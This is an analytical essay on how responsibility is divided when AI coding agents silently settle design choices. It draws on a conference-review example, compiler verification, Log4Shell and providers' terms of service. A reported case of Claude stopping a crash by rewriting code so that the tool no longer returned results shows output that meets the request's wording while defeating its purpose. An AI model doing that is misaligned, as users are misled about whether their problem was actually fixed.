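# Responsibility for AI tools that make design decisions

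## What does it mean to be responsible for what a tool produces?

Responsibility for the design choices of AI systems is a problem in ethics, law and software engineering. It concerns systems that produce software or other designs from a short request and decide points that the request left open. The most common are coding agents, which are AI products that plan, write, run and change software over many steps from a request in ordinary language. A company (the provider) supplies the AI model or the product around it, and a person or organisation (the user) directs the system and adopts its output. When one of the system's choices turns out badly, both the provider and the user can plausibly say that they never made it. People tend to decide who is responsible by comparing the system with something familiar, such as a compiler (a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions),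 a library of ready-made code, or an intern.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) report that 84% of developers used AI tools in 2025, with 47% using them daily. They observe that agents "silently fill in" the details that a prompt leaves out, and they illustrate the problem with an invented case about a conference.

### A choice that nobody noticed

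A man running an academic conference builds a web application to manage its papers. Each paper has a page with its text, status, authors, reviewers and reviews, and any logged-in person can see all of it. He asks a coding agent to add access control, meaning rules about who can see what. The agent returns a long plan, which includes one line about hiding reviewers' names from authors. He skims the plan, accepts it and gets a working page. Reviewers can still see who wrote each paper, so the review is single-blind. He would have chosen double-blind review, in which neither side learns who the other is, if he had been asked, but he didn't notice that there was a choice to make.

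A design decision is a choice that the instructions left open and that changes how the product behaves, what it costs or whom it puts at risk. The choice of single-blind review was one. "Add access control" fits both single-blind and double-blind review, but the difference matters to a junior author whose name reviewers can now see. Many of the agent's other choices, such as how to name variables and divide the code into files, were not design decisions because they don't affect authors or reviewers. Kasibatla and colleagues use a narrower definition for their own tool, limited to small, mostly independent choices about how a feature behaves. The definition should also cover cost and risk, because an agent that picks a paid database over a free one has made a choice that the user will have to pay for.

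A slip in carrying out an instruction is a different kind of fault. Suppose the user had written that authors must never learn who reviewed their paper, and the agent hid the names on the page but left them in a file that authors can download. That instruction is a specification, a statement of required behaviour against which anyone can judge the output right or wrong, and the output fails it. A test could catch the fault without anyone having to ask what the user would have liked. The single-blind page, by contrast, would pass every test that someone could write from the request alone.

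The line between the two is not sharp, because some requirements are too obvious to state. A user who asks for access control does not need to add that people without an account should be kept out, and an agent that lets them in has made a slip even though the user never mentioned them. Blind review is a clearer case because conferences run it both ways, so no shared convention settles what the user left unstated.

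### Kinds of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many senses the word has. *Hart on Responsibility*, a chapter about his scheme, lists the four he arrived at: responsibility that comes with a role, responsibility for causing something, liability, and the capacity to be responsible at all. Design decisions call for a slightly different division. Suppose a reviewer recognises a rival's name on a paper and marks it down, and the author finds out. The conference has a programme chair whose job includes setting the review policy, and it belongs to a learned society that promised authors anonymity in writing.

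| Kind | Question | A party on whom it can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What helped to bring the outcome about? | The coding agent, whose code left the authors' names visible |
| Responsibility for a task | Whose job was it to see to this? | The programme chair |
| Answerability | Who has a duty to explain and justify the choice to those entitled to ask? | The user, who put the page into service |
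| Blameworthiness | Who is a fair target of moral blame? | The reviewer, who knew what she was doing |
| Liability | Who has a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty? | The learned society, if its promise binds it |

Causal responsibility settles the least about who is to blame. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if he had no reason to expect an explosion, his blameworthiness is open to doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out. An outcome can also have many causes. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a poor interface and overconfidence all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to place the blame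 on any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. At least four parties contributed to the single-blind page, if one counts the provider's engineers.

Being answerable for something is different from being to blame for it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the difference with a driver who has hit a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him straight away, since he may have swerved to miss a child, but she can expect an explanation and can criticise him if he walks off without giving one. The explanation clears him of blame only if it is a good one. The user of the coding agent is in the same position. "I never saw that line" is an answer and may be sufficient, but the authors are entitled to hear it and to ask what he did to check.

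Some philosophers use "answerability" more narrowly. David Shoemaker, for example, limits it to a person's evaluative judgements. The user formed no judgement about single-blind review, so he is not answerable for it in Shoemaker's sense, but he still has a duty to explain it in Duff's sense.

Duff calls the stage after answerability "liability", which for him includes liability to moral blame. In the purely legal sense, a person can be liable without being to blame. English courts can convict someone of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters even if he could not reasonably have known he was doing so, which Duff thinks is unjust. He is more sympathetic to the Food Safety Act 1990, which imposes a strict duty to answer but not strict liability. Once the prosecution proves that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, she has to answer for it in court, but she avoids conviction if she proves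 that she took all reasonable precautions.

### Control and knowledge

A person is normally to blame for an outcome only if they could have influenced it (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what they were doing or permitting (the knowledge condition). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. Duff gives the example of a visitor who knocks over and breaks a Ming vase. If a running child shoved him into it, he is not to blame because he lacked control. If he hit it by opening a door and the owner had only just put it there, he is not to blame because he lacked knowledge.

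The user of the coding agent had control, at least in a thin sense, because he could have asked for double-blind review by adding one sentence to his request. It is harder to say whether he knew enough to be blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person might have to be aware of to be blameworthy: the action under a fitting description, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The user knew that he was adding access control but not that he was adopting single-blind review, and it never occurred to him that there was an alternative. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom the article quotes, holds that people are fair targets of blame only if they believed that alternatives were available. Carolina Sartorio disputes this, but she has in mind people who deliberate about a wrong action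 while believing they could not avoid it, and the user did not deliberate at all.

Ignorance can be a person's own fault. The same article imagines an employee of a fitness centre who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not excuse him. A user who skimmed the plan may be in a similar position. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that a person is to blame for staying ignorant only if he was aware, when he skipped the reading, that skipping it was wrong and what it might lead to. On that view, a user who skims plans because everybody does would not be to blame. The "should have known" standard is more demanding because it depends on what a careful user would have noticed. Even a careful user would have had a hard time, because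 the plan contained a sentence about hiding reviewers from authors, and the user would have had to notice that it contained none about hiding authors from reviewers.

The standard account treats control and knowledge as separate conditions, but some philosophers make knowledge a component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. On their view, the user's control looks weaker. He could have typed the extra sentence, but he didn't know it was needed.

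### The ordinary view of tools

Responsibility for most machines is easy to assign. For this purpose, a tool is something whose effects people attribute to its makers and users, because it settles no important question that they left open. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes the usual rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences while a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual justifies this rule. It describes how the machine will behave in normal use, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, who can then predict the machine's behavior and use it as she decides.

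For simple things, a shared understanding of how they work takes the place of a written manual. If a man burns his house down with a candle he was using properly, people hold him responsible. If the candle explodes, they hold the manufacturer responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. Sometimes no one is responsible under this rule, and society bears the loss. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it from Earth through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

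Under this rule, the user is responsible for the single-blind page and the provider is not, because the agent did what the provider offered: it took a request, produced a plan and wrote code that runs. But the rule holds the user responsible because a manual let him predict what the machine would do, and he could not have learned from any manual that a request for access control yields single-blind review. The ordinary view assumes that a specification fixes in advance everything the machine will do that matters, and the example strains that assumption. Once the assumption fails, the fact that the agent worked as advertised no longer shows that the user was in control.

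McDermid, Morgan and Porter, who write about the safety of autonomous systems, say there is a semantic gap when the normal conditions for completely specifying the intended function are absent. They distinguish this from gaps in responsibility and liability, which is useful because showing that a request was incomplete does not by itself show that nobody is to blame.

Matthias raises a different problem. He considers machines that keep learning after delivery, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. Because the manufacturer can no longer predict what these machines will do, they can cause harm that seems to call for someone to blame when no one meets the conditions for blame. He calls this a responsibility gap. The problem with the conference page doesn't depend on such learning. Even if the provider knew that its model tends to pick single-blind review, the request would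 still leave the type of review open.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) presents a closer thought experiment, in which robots in an automated car factory find that a part is missing and change the design to work around it instead of halting. The car runs, but it differs from the intended design in a way that the person who pressed the start button could not have foreseen. The ordinary rule still partly applies because the car departs from a blueprint, whereas the conference page had no blueprint to depart from.

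A defender of the ordinary view can reply that anyone who gives a vague request knows the machine will have to complete it, and accepts the risk. That reply should gain force as coding agents become familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, when few people had met one. It spread much faster than he expected. His surprise was arguably some excuse then, but it would be none today. Users could likewise come to be expected to know that coding agents make choices nobody asked for. Even then, a user who expects an unrequested choice somewhere in a long plan would not know to check the review policy in particular.

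### Three senses of "agent"

The word "agent" can cause confusion because it has several meanings. Philosophers use it for something that selects actions toward a goal, and sometimes only for beings that can also bear moral responsibility. In law, an agent is a party that acts for another, as an estate agent acts for a seller. A coding agent is a type of product, and its moral or legal standing can't be inferred from the name alone.

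Arguments about responsibility go wrong when the word "agent" changes meaning partway through. Someone might reason that coding agents are agents, that agents are responsible for what they choose, and that the coding agent is therefore responsible for choosing single-blind review. This argument uses "agent" first for a product and then for a being that can bear blame. In a legal version, people are responsible for what their agents do on their behalf, so the user is responsible for whatever the coding agent does. Perhaps the user should be, but somebody would first have to show that the law treats the software as a party, or give some other reason. "Autonomous" is ambiguous in a similar way. In moral philosophy it can describe a person who acts on her own motives, whereas computer scientists often mean only that a system does complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop.

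Calderonio writes that if an AI system's unplanned operation is an action, then machines are agents and should bear responsibility. He denies that such operations are actions, because the machine runs only after a person starts it and its ability to adapt was in the program from the beginning. This denial is unnecessary, because something can be an agent without being morally responsible. Very young children and animals are agents in the thin sense, but people generally take them to lack the capacities for moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Similarly, a coding agent can select single-blind review without being a candidate for blame.

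Whether anyone could usefully sanction the conference organiser's coding agent is a separate question. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment. The rule does not depend on a belief that ships are conscious. Owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, but the court can reach the ship. Leibo and colleagues suggest similar treatment for some AI systems, especially those without an identifiable owner. The case is weaker for the coding agent, because its provider and user are easy to find.

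A stricter view appears on a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023): "a computer can never be held accountable", and so it must never make a management decision. The coding agent made a modest management decision when it set a conference's review policy. Comparing that agent to a compiler, a library or an intern brings in assumptions about who decides, who can check the result and who can be penalized.

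## Who answers for an error if the AI system is treated as a compiler?

If a coding agent is like a compiler, most of the responsibility falls on the user. The request is the source code and the user is the programmer. A page that fits the request therefore counts as the user's own work, including its use of single-blind review. Programmers accept this arrangement with real compilers because a compiler comes with a guarantee precise enough to show who made a mistake.

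### The promise

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, and decides many details along the way, such as where to store a value or whether to reorder two calculations for speed. The programmer can ignore these details as long as the compiled program does what the source code prescribes, a property called semantic preservation.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved that it preserves semantics. It was the first realistic compiler with a machine-checked proof of this, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). The proof covers a program's observable behaviour, which CompCert's *Context and motivations* defines as whether the program finishes, whether it ends in an error, and what it reads and writes. It does not cover running time or memory use, so a compiled program can be slow without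 violating the guarantee.

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, reaches the exact condition by relaxing one that is too strict. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled program and B for an observable behaviour. The strictest condition is that S and C have exactly the same behaviours:

for every B, S can show B if and only if C can show B.

This condition is too strong, because the C language does not fix the order in which a program evaluates some expressions. A source program can therefore have several allowed behaviours, and the compiler has to pick one. So Leroy requires only that every behaviour of the compiled code C is also a behaviour of the source program S.

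Even that is too strict for programs that can "go wrong", for example by dividing by zero. If nothing uses the result of a division, a compiler can sensibly delete it, and the compiled program then runs smoothly where the source would have failed. Leroy therefore limits the condition to safe programs, meaning those that cannot go wrong:

if S is safe, then for every B, if C can show B, S can show B.

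If the source has no undefined behaviour, every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source allows. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) explains that for programs that do go wrong, CompCert's theorem still requires the events before the failure to match. The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, even though it would be useless.

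Leroy compares this with a weaker guarantee, that the compiled program meets whatever specification the source meets. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number", the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. This satisfies the weaker guarantee but not the stronger one. A coding agent that starts from a request in ordinary language can offer only the weaker guarantee, because there is no source program whose output it must match. The user asks for a prime and the agent picks one, which is a design decision if it matters which prime the program prints.

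### Dividing the errors

CompCert's developers derive from their theorem that if every behaviour the source allows meets a specification, the compiled program meets it too. This result also helps identify who is at fault when a compiled program does something unwanted. The programmer made the mistake if the source allowed that behaviour, and the compiler's makers did if the source ruled it out. Anyone who knows the language standard can find out which by reading the source, without asking what the programmer had in mind.

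| What happened | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The source allows the unwanted behaviour | The programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign | The programmer |
| The source rules the behaviour out | The compiled program adds where the source subtracts | The compiler's makers |
| The source allows several behaviours and the programmer counted on one | The program evaluates two expressions in an unexpected order | The programmer |
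| The source has undefined behaviour | The program divides by zero | The programmer, if one goes by the standard |

CompCert's developers say the proof leaves out about 10% of the compiler's algorithms, including those that assemble and link the final program. The proof also depends on correct mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor. It does not rule out errors in those algorithms or descriptions, but such an error is still a mistranslation and the toolmakers' fault.

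### How often compilers break the promise

Most programmers use compilers without any such proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to test these compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program prints a number that summarises the values of its variables. They compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If two numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually showed which.

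This method works only if each program has a single correct result. Csmith's programs therefore avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and do not depend on its 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options and need not choose the same one each time.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, got a comparison between 1 and 255 wrong at every optimisation setting. Programmers often turn optimisation off to avoid such bugs, but the researchers found two mistranslation bugs in GCC and nine in its rival LLVM that appeared even then.

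Although bugs were common, mistranslations were rare. In a run of one million random programs, the error rate was 0.0054% for GCC 4.5.0 and 0.0002% for LLVM 2.8. The rates were low partly because both teams had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found. The test programs were also far stranger than those people normally write. CompCert did better, with six mistranslation bugs found in the part that its proof did not cover. After its developers had worked on the reports, six years of processor time spent on testing found no more.

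A compiler's promise to translate code correctly can be useful even if it doesn't always hold. When GCC mistranslated a comparison, nobody could reasonably blame the programmer who wrote it. Because mistranslation is so rare, a programmer whose program fails should suspect their own code first.

### Undefined behaviour and the Linux kernel

This division is hard to apply to undefined behaviour. The C standard gives some operations no meaning, such as reading through a null pointer (a pointer that refers to nothing) or adding to an integer until it overflows. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) explains that the designers of C wanted to avoid the overhead of checking for such operations every time a program runs. They chose to trust programmers never to write them, and compiler writers rely on that trust when they design optimisations.

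In 2009, this caused a security hole in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A driver for virtual network devices contained these lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads a value through the pointer `tun`. The next two check whether `tun` is null and, if so, leave the function. The programmer should have put the check before the read. Normally this would have been a minor bug, because reading through a null pointer in the kernel stops the process. But an attacker could make memory address zero readable, so that the read succeeded. The check would still have caught the null pointer, but GCC had deleted it. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, so GCC assumed from the read that `tun` was not null and removed the check as dead code. Someone with an ordinary account on the machine could use this to take control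 of it.

People disagreed about who was to blame:

- **The driver's author.** A reader commenting on LWN's *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2* (2009) called the code "patently idiotic", though he was also worried that GCC had dropped the check silently.
- **GCC's developers.** In a mailing-list thread, *Linux "NULL pointer dereferece" in the News* (2009), one user insisted that it was a compiler bug whatever the "language lawyer" developers said. Another replied that the kernel developers had accepted it as a kernel bug and the compiler developers had said it wasn't theirs.
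- **Whoever built the kernel.** GCC has an option that keeps such checks, and the security researcher Brad Spengler argued that leaving it out was a vulnerability in its own right. The official record, which CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897* reproduces, places the flaw in the kernel but adds that it arises when that option is missing.
- **The lack of a warning.** Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, replied to Spengler that if GCC can work out that a check is useless, it could tell the programmer.

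Under Leroy's condition, the driver's author was at fault, because the source was not safe and the compiler's guarantee did not cover it. But the author's mistake alone would have caused a crash, and GCC's deletion turned it into a security hole. Wang and colleagues accept that the deletion was legal. They add that the rules are subtle, and that compiler writers find it hard to tell a legitimate optimisation from one that defeats the programmer's purpose. Their remedy, which is close to Sabin's, is a checker that warns about code a compiler may discard because the source is unsafe. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that it found. Wang and colleagues also estimated that 40% of the 8,575 C and C++ packages in a version of Debian Linux contained such code.

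In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues examined 4,827 bug reports and kernel patches and found 122 security bugs that came from compilers working correctly. Compiler developers usually mark such reports "invalid". One kind involves no undefined behaviour. A programmer writes a line that wipes a secret from memory, and the compiler deletes that line because the program never reads that memory again. The program's observable behaviour is unchanged, but the secret stays in memory, where an attacker may find it.

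The same researchers surveyed 62 people with, on average, seven years of experience in C. Only 48.4% knew that compilers rely on the absence of undefined behaviour. Asked who was responsible for the resulting security bugs, on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer) to 9 (entirely the compiler), they gave an average of 5.81. Following the standard would have put them near 1, so these respondents did not simply follow it. But their average was close to neutral and few of them were compiler developers, so the survey doesn't show that programmers as a group blame compilers.

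GCC's deletion of the check was a design decision by the definition above, because the source left the case open and the choice changed whom the program put at risk. So compilers make design decisions too, and the neat division of errors doesn't hold when they do. But this is rare, and the C standard lists the kinds of undefined behaviour, so arguably a professional should have known them. Nobody can write such a list for requests in ordinary language, which leave most things open. Kernel developers stopped arguing and began to build the kernel with the option that keeps the checks.

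### When a tool's output may go unchecked

Safety standards require makers of aircraft and cars to consider what would happen if a tool made a mistake and whether anyone would notice. The makers can't rely on a general presumption that their tools work.

In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, whose failure would have no effect on safety. A team must qualify a tool, meaning that it must show the tool can be trusted for a particular job, if the tool replaces or reduces a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Three criteria determine how demanding this is:

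- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify cutting back on some other step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team does not use its results in that further way.

A companion standard, DO-330, lists what the team must show at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool under Criterion 1 needs TQL-1 for Level A software, and the requirement drops one step per software level to TQL-4 for Level D. A tool under Criterion 2 needs TQL-4 for Levels A and B and TQL-5 for Levels C and D. A tool under Criterion 3 always needs TQL-5.

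The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, applies similar criteria in a different order. A tool has impact class TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Its error detection class is TD1 if there is high confidence that someone would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. A TI2 tool with TD1 gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification. With TD2 it gets TCL2, and with TD3 it gets TCL3, which requires the most evidence.

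The same tool can end up in different classes depending on what people do with its output:

| Tool and use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler; the team thoroughly tests the compiled program | No qualification | TI2, TD1 |
| Compiler; the team checks only the source code | Criterion 1 | TI2, TD3 |
| Test tool that reports passes and failures | Criterion 3, or 2 if the team skips another step because of it | TI2; detection depends on the other checks |
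| Coding agent; people review and test all its code against their own requirements | No qualification | TI2, TD1 or TD2 |
| Coding agent; nobody checks its code | Criterion 1 | TI2, TD3 |

Developers of critical software have mostly distrusted their compilers. Leroy reports that they test more, turn optimisation off and, in extreme cases, read the compiled code by hand. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) also mentions disabling almost all optimisations to make qualification easier. A verified compiler gives them another option. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers compile its code with CompCert and strictly avoid the features that CompCert's proof does not cover.

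A coding agent that writes unchecked code for Level A software would need TQL-1, which requires evidence about how the toolmaker specified, designed, coded and tested the tool. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights set by training, so there is little design or code to trace back to requirements. Using a model as an extra check on code that people wrote would be much easier to justify, because that use falls under Criterion 3, and TQL-5 mainly requires evidence that the tool does what its users need.

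Even if an AI tool were qualified, its design decisions would go unchecked, because qualification compares a tool with written requirements for its use. The language standard supplies most of these for a compiler, but no requirement specifies which kind of blind review an agent should pick when the user hasn't chosen one. A single-blind page is not a malfunction, so neither standard's tool rules would catch it.

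Elsewhere, DO-178C covers such choices as "derived requirements", which developers add themselves and cannot trace to any higher-level requirement. Developers must identify them, give a reason for each and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This is a sensible rule for design decisions, but it depends on developers knowing which ones they have added. A team that adopts an agent's code without spotting the choices in it can't report them.

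### Are language models the new compilers?

Das (2025), a programmer who has spent over a decade writing a compiler for fun, finds that early compilers faced nearly all of his own objections to AI coding. People complained that compilers produced bad code, took control away from programmers and left them ignorant of how their machines worked. Compilers improved, and the loss of control turned out to be worth it. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, notes that early compilers were so unreliable that programmers treated the machine-level code as the final authority on what a program did. Comparing AI systems to compilers in this way implies that language models are where compilers were in the 1950s, and that users will eventually stop reading the code.

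Das also sees a difference in what people keep. A programmer keeps and edits the source code and throws the compiled program away, while users of AI tools keep the generated code and discard the prompt. They are like a programmer who has to maintain a compiler's raw output by hand. If the agent were really a compiler, the user would answer for the request and could ignore the code. Instead, the user becomes responsible for maintaining code that someone else's product generated.

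Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that ordinary compilers have bugs but argues that developers can fix them in a way they can't fix a language model's mistakes. When someone reports a compiler bug, the developers can find the faulty lines, repair them and add a test that guards against the bug's return. With a language model, nobody can reliably say which weights caused a particular mistake or adjust them to correct it. A model provider is therefore less able than a compiler maker to answer for errors. It can apologise for a bad choice and retrain the model, but it can't offer the same assurance that the choice won't recur.

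*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, makes the most direct case against the comparison, arguing that a compiler is guaranteed to preserve the meaning of a program and a language model is not. The author asked three leading models of the time to translate a small C function, which adds one to an integer, into Python. All three produced the obvious translation, but none pointed out that a Python integer can grow without limit, whereas overflow in C is undefined.

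The example is weaker than it looks, because the translation is correct by Leroy's condition. It agrees with the C function whenever the C function has a defined result, and the condition requires nothing of a compiler when the result is undefined. The underlying complaint is that the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler did on overflow. People made the same complaint about GCC and the kernel, so it applies to compilers as well as to language models.

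In a second, more telling story from the same article, a developer asked the AI model Claude for help after his run of Vendetect, a plagiarism detection tool, crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer returned results. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization. "Fix the crash" is not a program whose meaning a tool could preserve, and Claude satisfied the wording of the request while defeating Vendetect's purpose.

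### Whether determinism is the crux

Trail of Bits and Loukides both base much of their argument on determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually lack this property. Loukides considers fixing this by setting a model's "temperature", which controls random variation, to zero, but he says this works only while the prompt and the model stay the same. Users constantly reword their prompts, and providers update their models.

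Even if a provider overcame all this and sold a coding agent that never changed and always gave the same answer to the same request, that would not make the agent's choices the user's. Asked to add access control, the agent would choose single-blind review every time, but the user would still not have asked for single-blind review or noticed the choice.

Conversely, a C compiler that chose at random, each time it ran, which of two expressions to evaluate first would still meet Leroy's condition if the language allowed both orders. Das makes the same point about real compilers, noting that some optimisations are not deterministic and that programmers don't mind as long as the meaning of the source is preserved. Determinism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the compiler's guarantee, which depends on whether the input already settles everything the user cares about.

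Still, one could expect users to know more if an agent were deterministic. If its choices never varied, the provider could document them, and a user could test a request before relying on the result. A published note that access control defaults to single-blind review would partly serve as the operating manual that, in Matthias's account, makes an operator responsible for a machine. A user who ignored the note would have a weaker excuse. But it would help only with requests the provider had anticipated, and a small change in a request's wording could lead to a different answer.

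### Restoring the promise with proofs and tests

A defender of the comparison can reply that a separate program could provide the guarantee instead of the model. Leroy describes how this works for an untrusted compiler. After each run, a program called a validator compares the compiled code with the source. It approves the code only if it can establish that the two have the same meaning, and otherwise reports an error. If someone has proved the validator correct, the untrusted compiler and the validator together provide as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. This result doesn't depend on how the compiler works, so a language model could take its place.

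This is a good answer for translating one programming language into another. The validator would sometimes reject correct translations, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. But responsibility for errors would again be divided between the validator's makers, who would answer for any wrong translation it accepted, and the programmer, who would answer for errors in the original program. Trail of Bits calls for tools of this kind, although it expects them to be hard to build.

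A validator can't check code against a request in ordinary language, so someone has to write a formal specification first. A proof can then show that the code meets the specification, but not that it does what the user wanted. If the specification says "print a prime number", an agent can print 11 and prove that it is prime, even though the user needed 7. Writing a fuller specification takes a lot of work. tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* gives the example of a request to keep the 100 most-used data structures in memory and move the rest to disk. "Good performance" could then mean total running time, peak memory or disk use, and each would need its own measurements on realistic data.

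Tests have the same limitation, and the article warns against relying on tests the same tool wrote. An agent that had chosen single-blind review would naturally test that authors cannot see reviewers' names, and the test would pass.

The article proposes that people review something shorter and more precise than code. The user and the model would work out a description in a small language made for the subject, the user would check it, and an ordinary deterministic program would generate most of the code from it. For the conference, the description could be a table with a row for each role and a column for each piece of information. The cell for reviewers and authors' names would need a yes or a no. A user who filled it in would have made the decision himself, so the comparison with a compiler would be fair to him. But the table would contain only the questions its designers had thought of,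 so if the agent also picked a paid database to store the papers, the table would not show that choice.

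## Who answers if the output is treated as a third-party library?

If a coding agent's output is like a library, the user is like a company that builds third-party code into its product. The conference organiser did not write the access-control code, but he chose to use it, so he has to test it, keep it up to date and answer to the authors if it fails. This comparison seems to suit design decisions better than the compiler comparison did, because every library contains choices that its users never made. Programmers can accept those choices because other people maintain and use the library, but generated code usually has neither a maintainer nor other users.

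### How a library divides responsibility

A library's maintainers write it, fix it and publish its interface, which lists the functions other programs can call and what each one does. The integrator, who builds the library into a product, chooses the library, tests whether it suits the product and installs new versions when the maintainers fix faults.

A library's interface partly specifies what its code should do, so if a function doesn't return what its description says it will, the maintainers made a mistake. They are rarely liable for it, because open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share the code, usually disclaim liability. Under the Apache License 2.0, for example, code is provided "as is", without warranty, and each user is solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. Maintainers are still answerable by custom, since people expect them to explain and fix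 faults.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library under the Apache License that Java programs use to record their activity. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, someone in the open-source community submitted code for a new way of looking up data in July 2013, and the Log4j team reviewed and accepted it. The feature contained a serious flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell. An attacker who could get specially written text into the record could make Log4j fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it.

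Developers built Log4j into thousands of other software packages over the next eight years. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project. Another party made it public on 9 December, a day before the Foundation released a fixed version. Researchers soon found more faults in Log4j, and fixing them took three more versions. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

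| Party | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j's volunteer maintainers | Review new features and repair faults | They reviewed the feature in 2013 without spotting the flaw, and had a repair in the code 11 days after the report |
| Companies whose products contained Log4j | Know where they had used it and issue updates | Many had to search for it, and some were slow to issue updates |
| Organisations running those products | Find and upgrade the affected systems | One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response |

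These duties are partly a matter of good practice, and the Cyber Safety Review Board did not set out to assign blame for the Log4j flaw. It concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteer developers lacked the resources for such a review. The developers added that automated security tests would have missed it. The lack of resources and the limits of automated testing both weaken the case for blaming them. Companies that used Log4j had less of an excuse once the flaw was public. The US Federal Trade Commission warned that it would use its full legal authority against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data.

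The lookup feature was a design decision that most integrators never noticed. They used the library to record what their programs did, but the feature also let outsiders run code on their machines. The feature request and the code were public, so anyone could examine them, and once one engineer had found the flaw, every integrator could use the same repair. Finding all the copies was difficult because the maintainers, like most open-source developers, had no list of who used their library.

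### The terms of AI coding tools

Providers of coding tools disclaim responsibility much as open-source maintainers do. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents covering nine products, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted their clauses under four headings: ownership of inputs and outputs, responsibility and liability, data use, and automated or delegated work. For example, they put OpenAI's statement that users own the output under ownership, and its requirement that users check the output for accuracy under responsibility. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

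The provider typically gives users whatever rights it has in the output and leaves them to ensure that it is correct and lawful. Anthropic's consumer terms put use of the service "solely at your own risk" and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Treude reports the same pattern for all nine providers, but the evidence is uneven. The paper quotes no terms for Amazon's CodeWhisperer, and its sample contains only a 2023 service level agreement for that tool.

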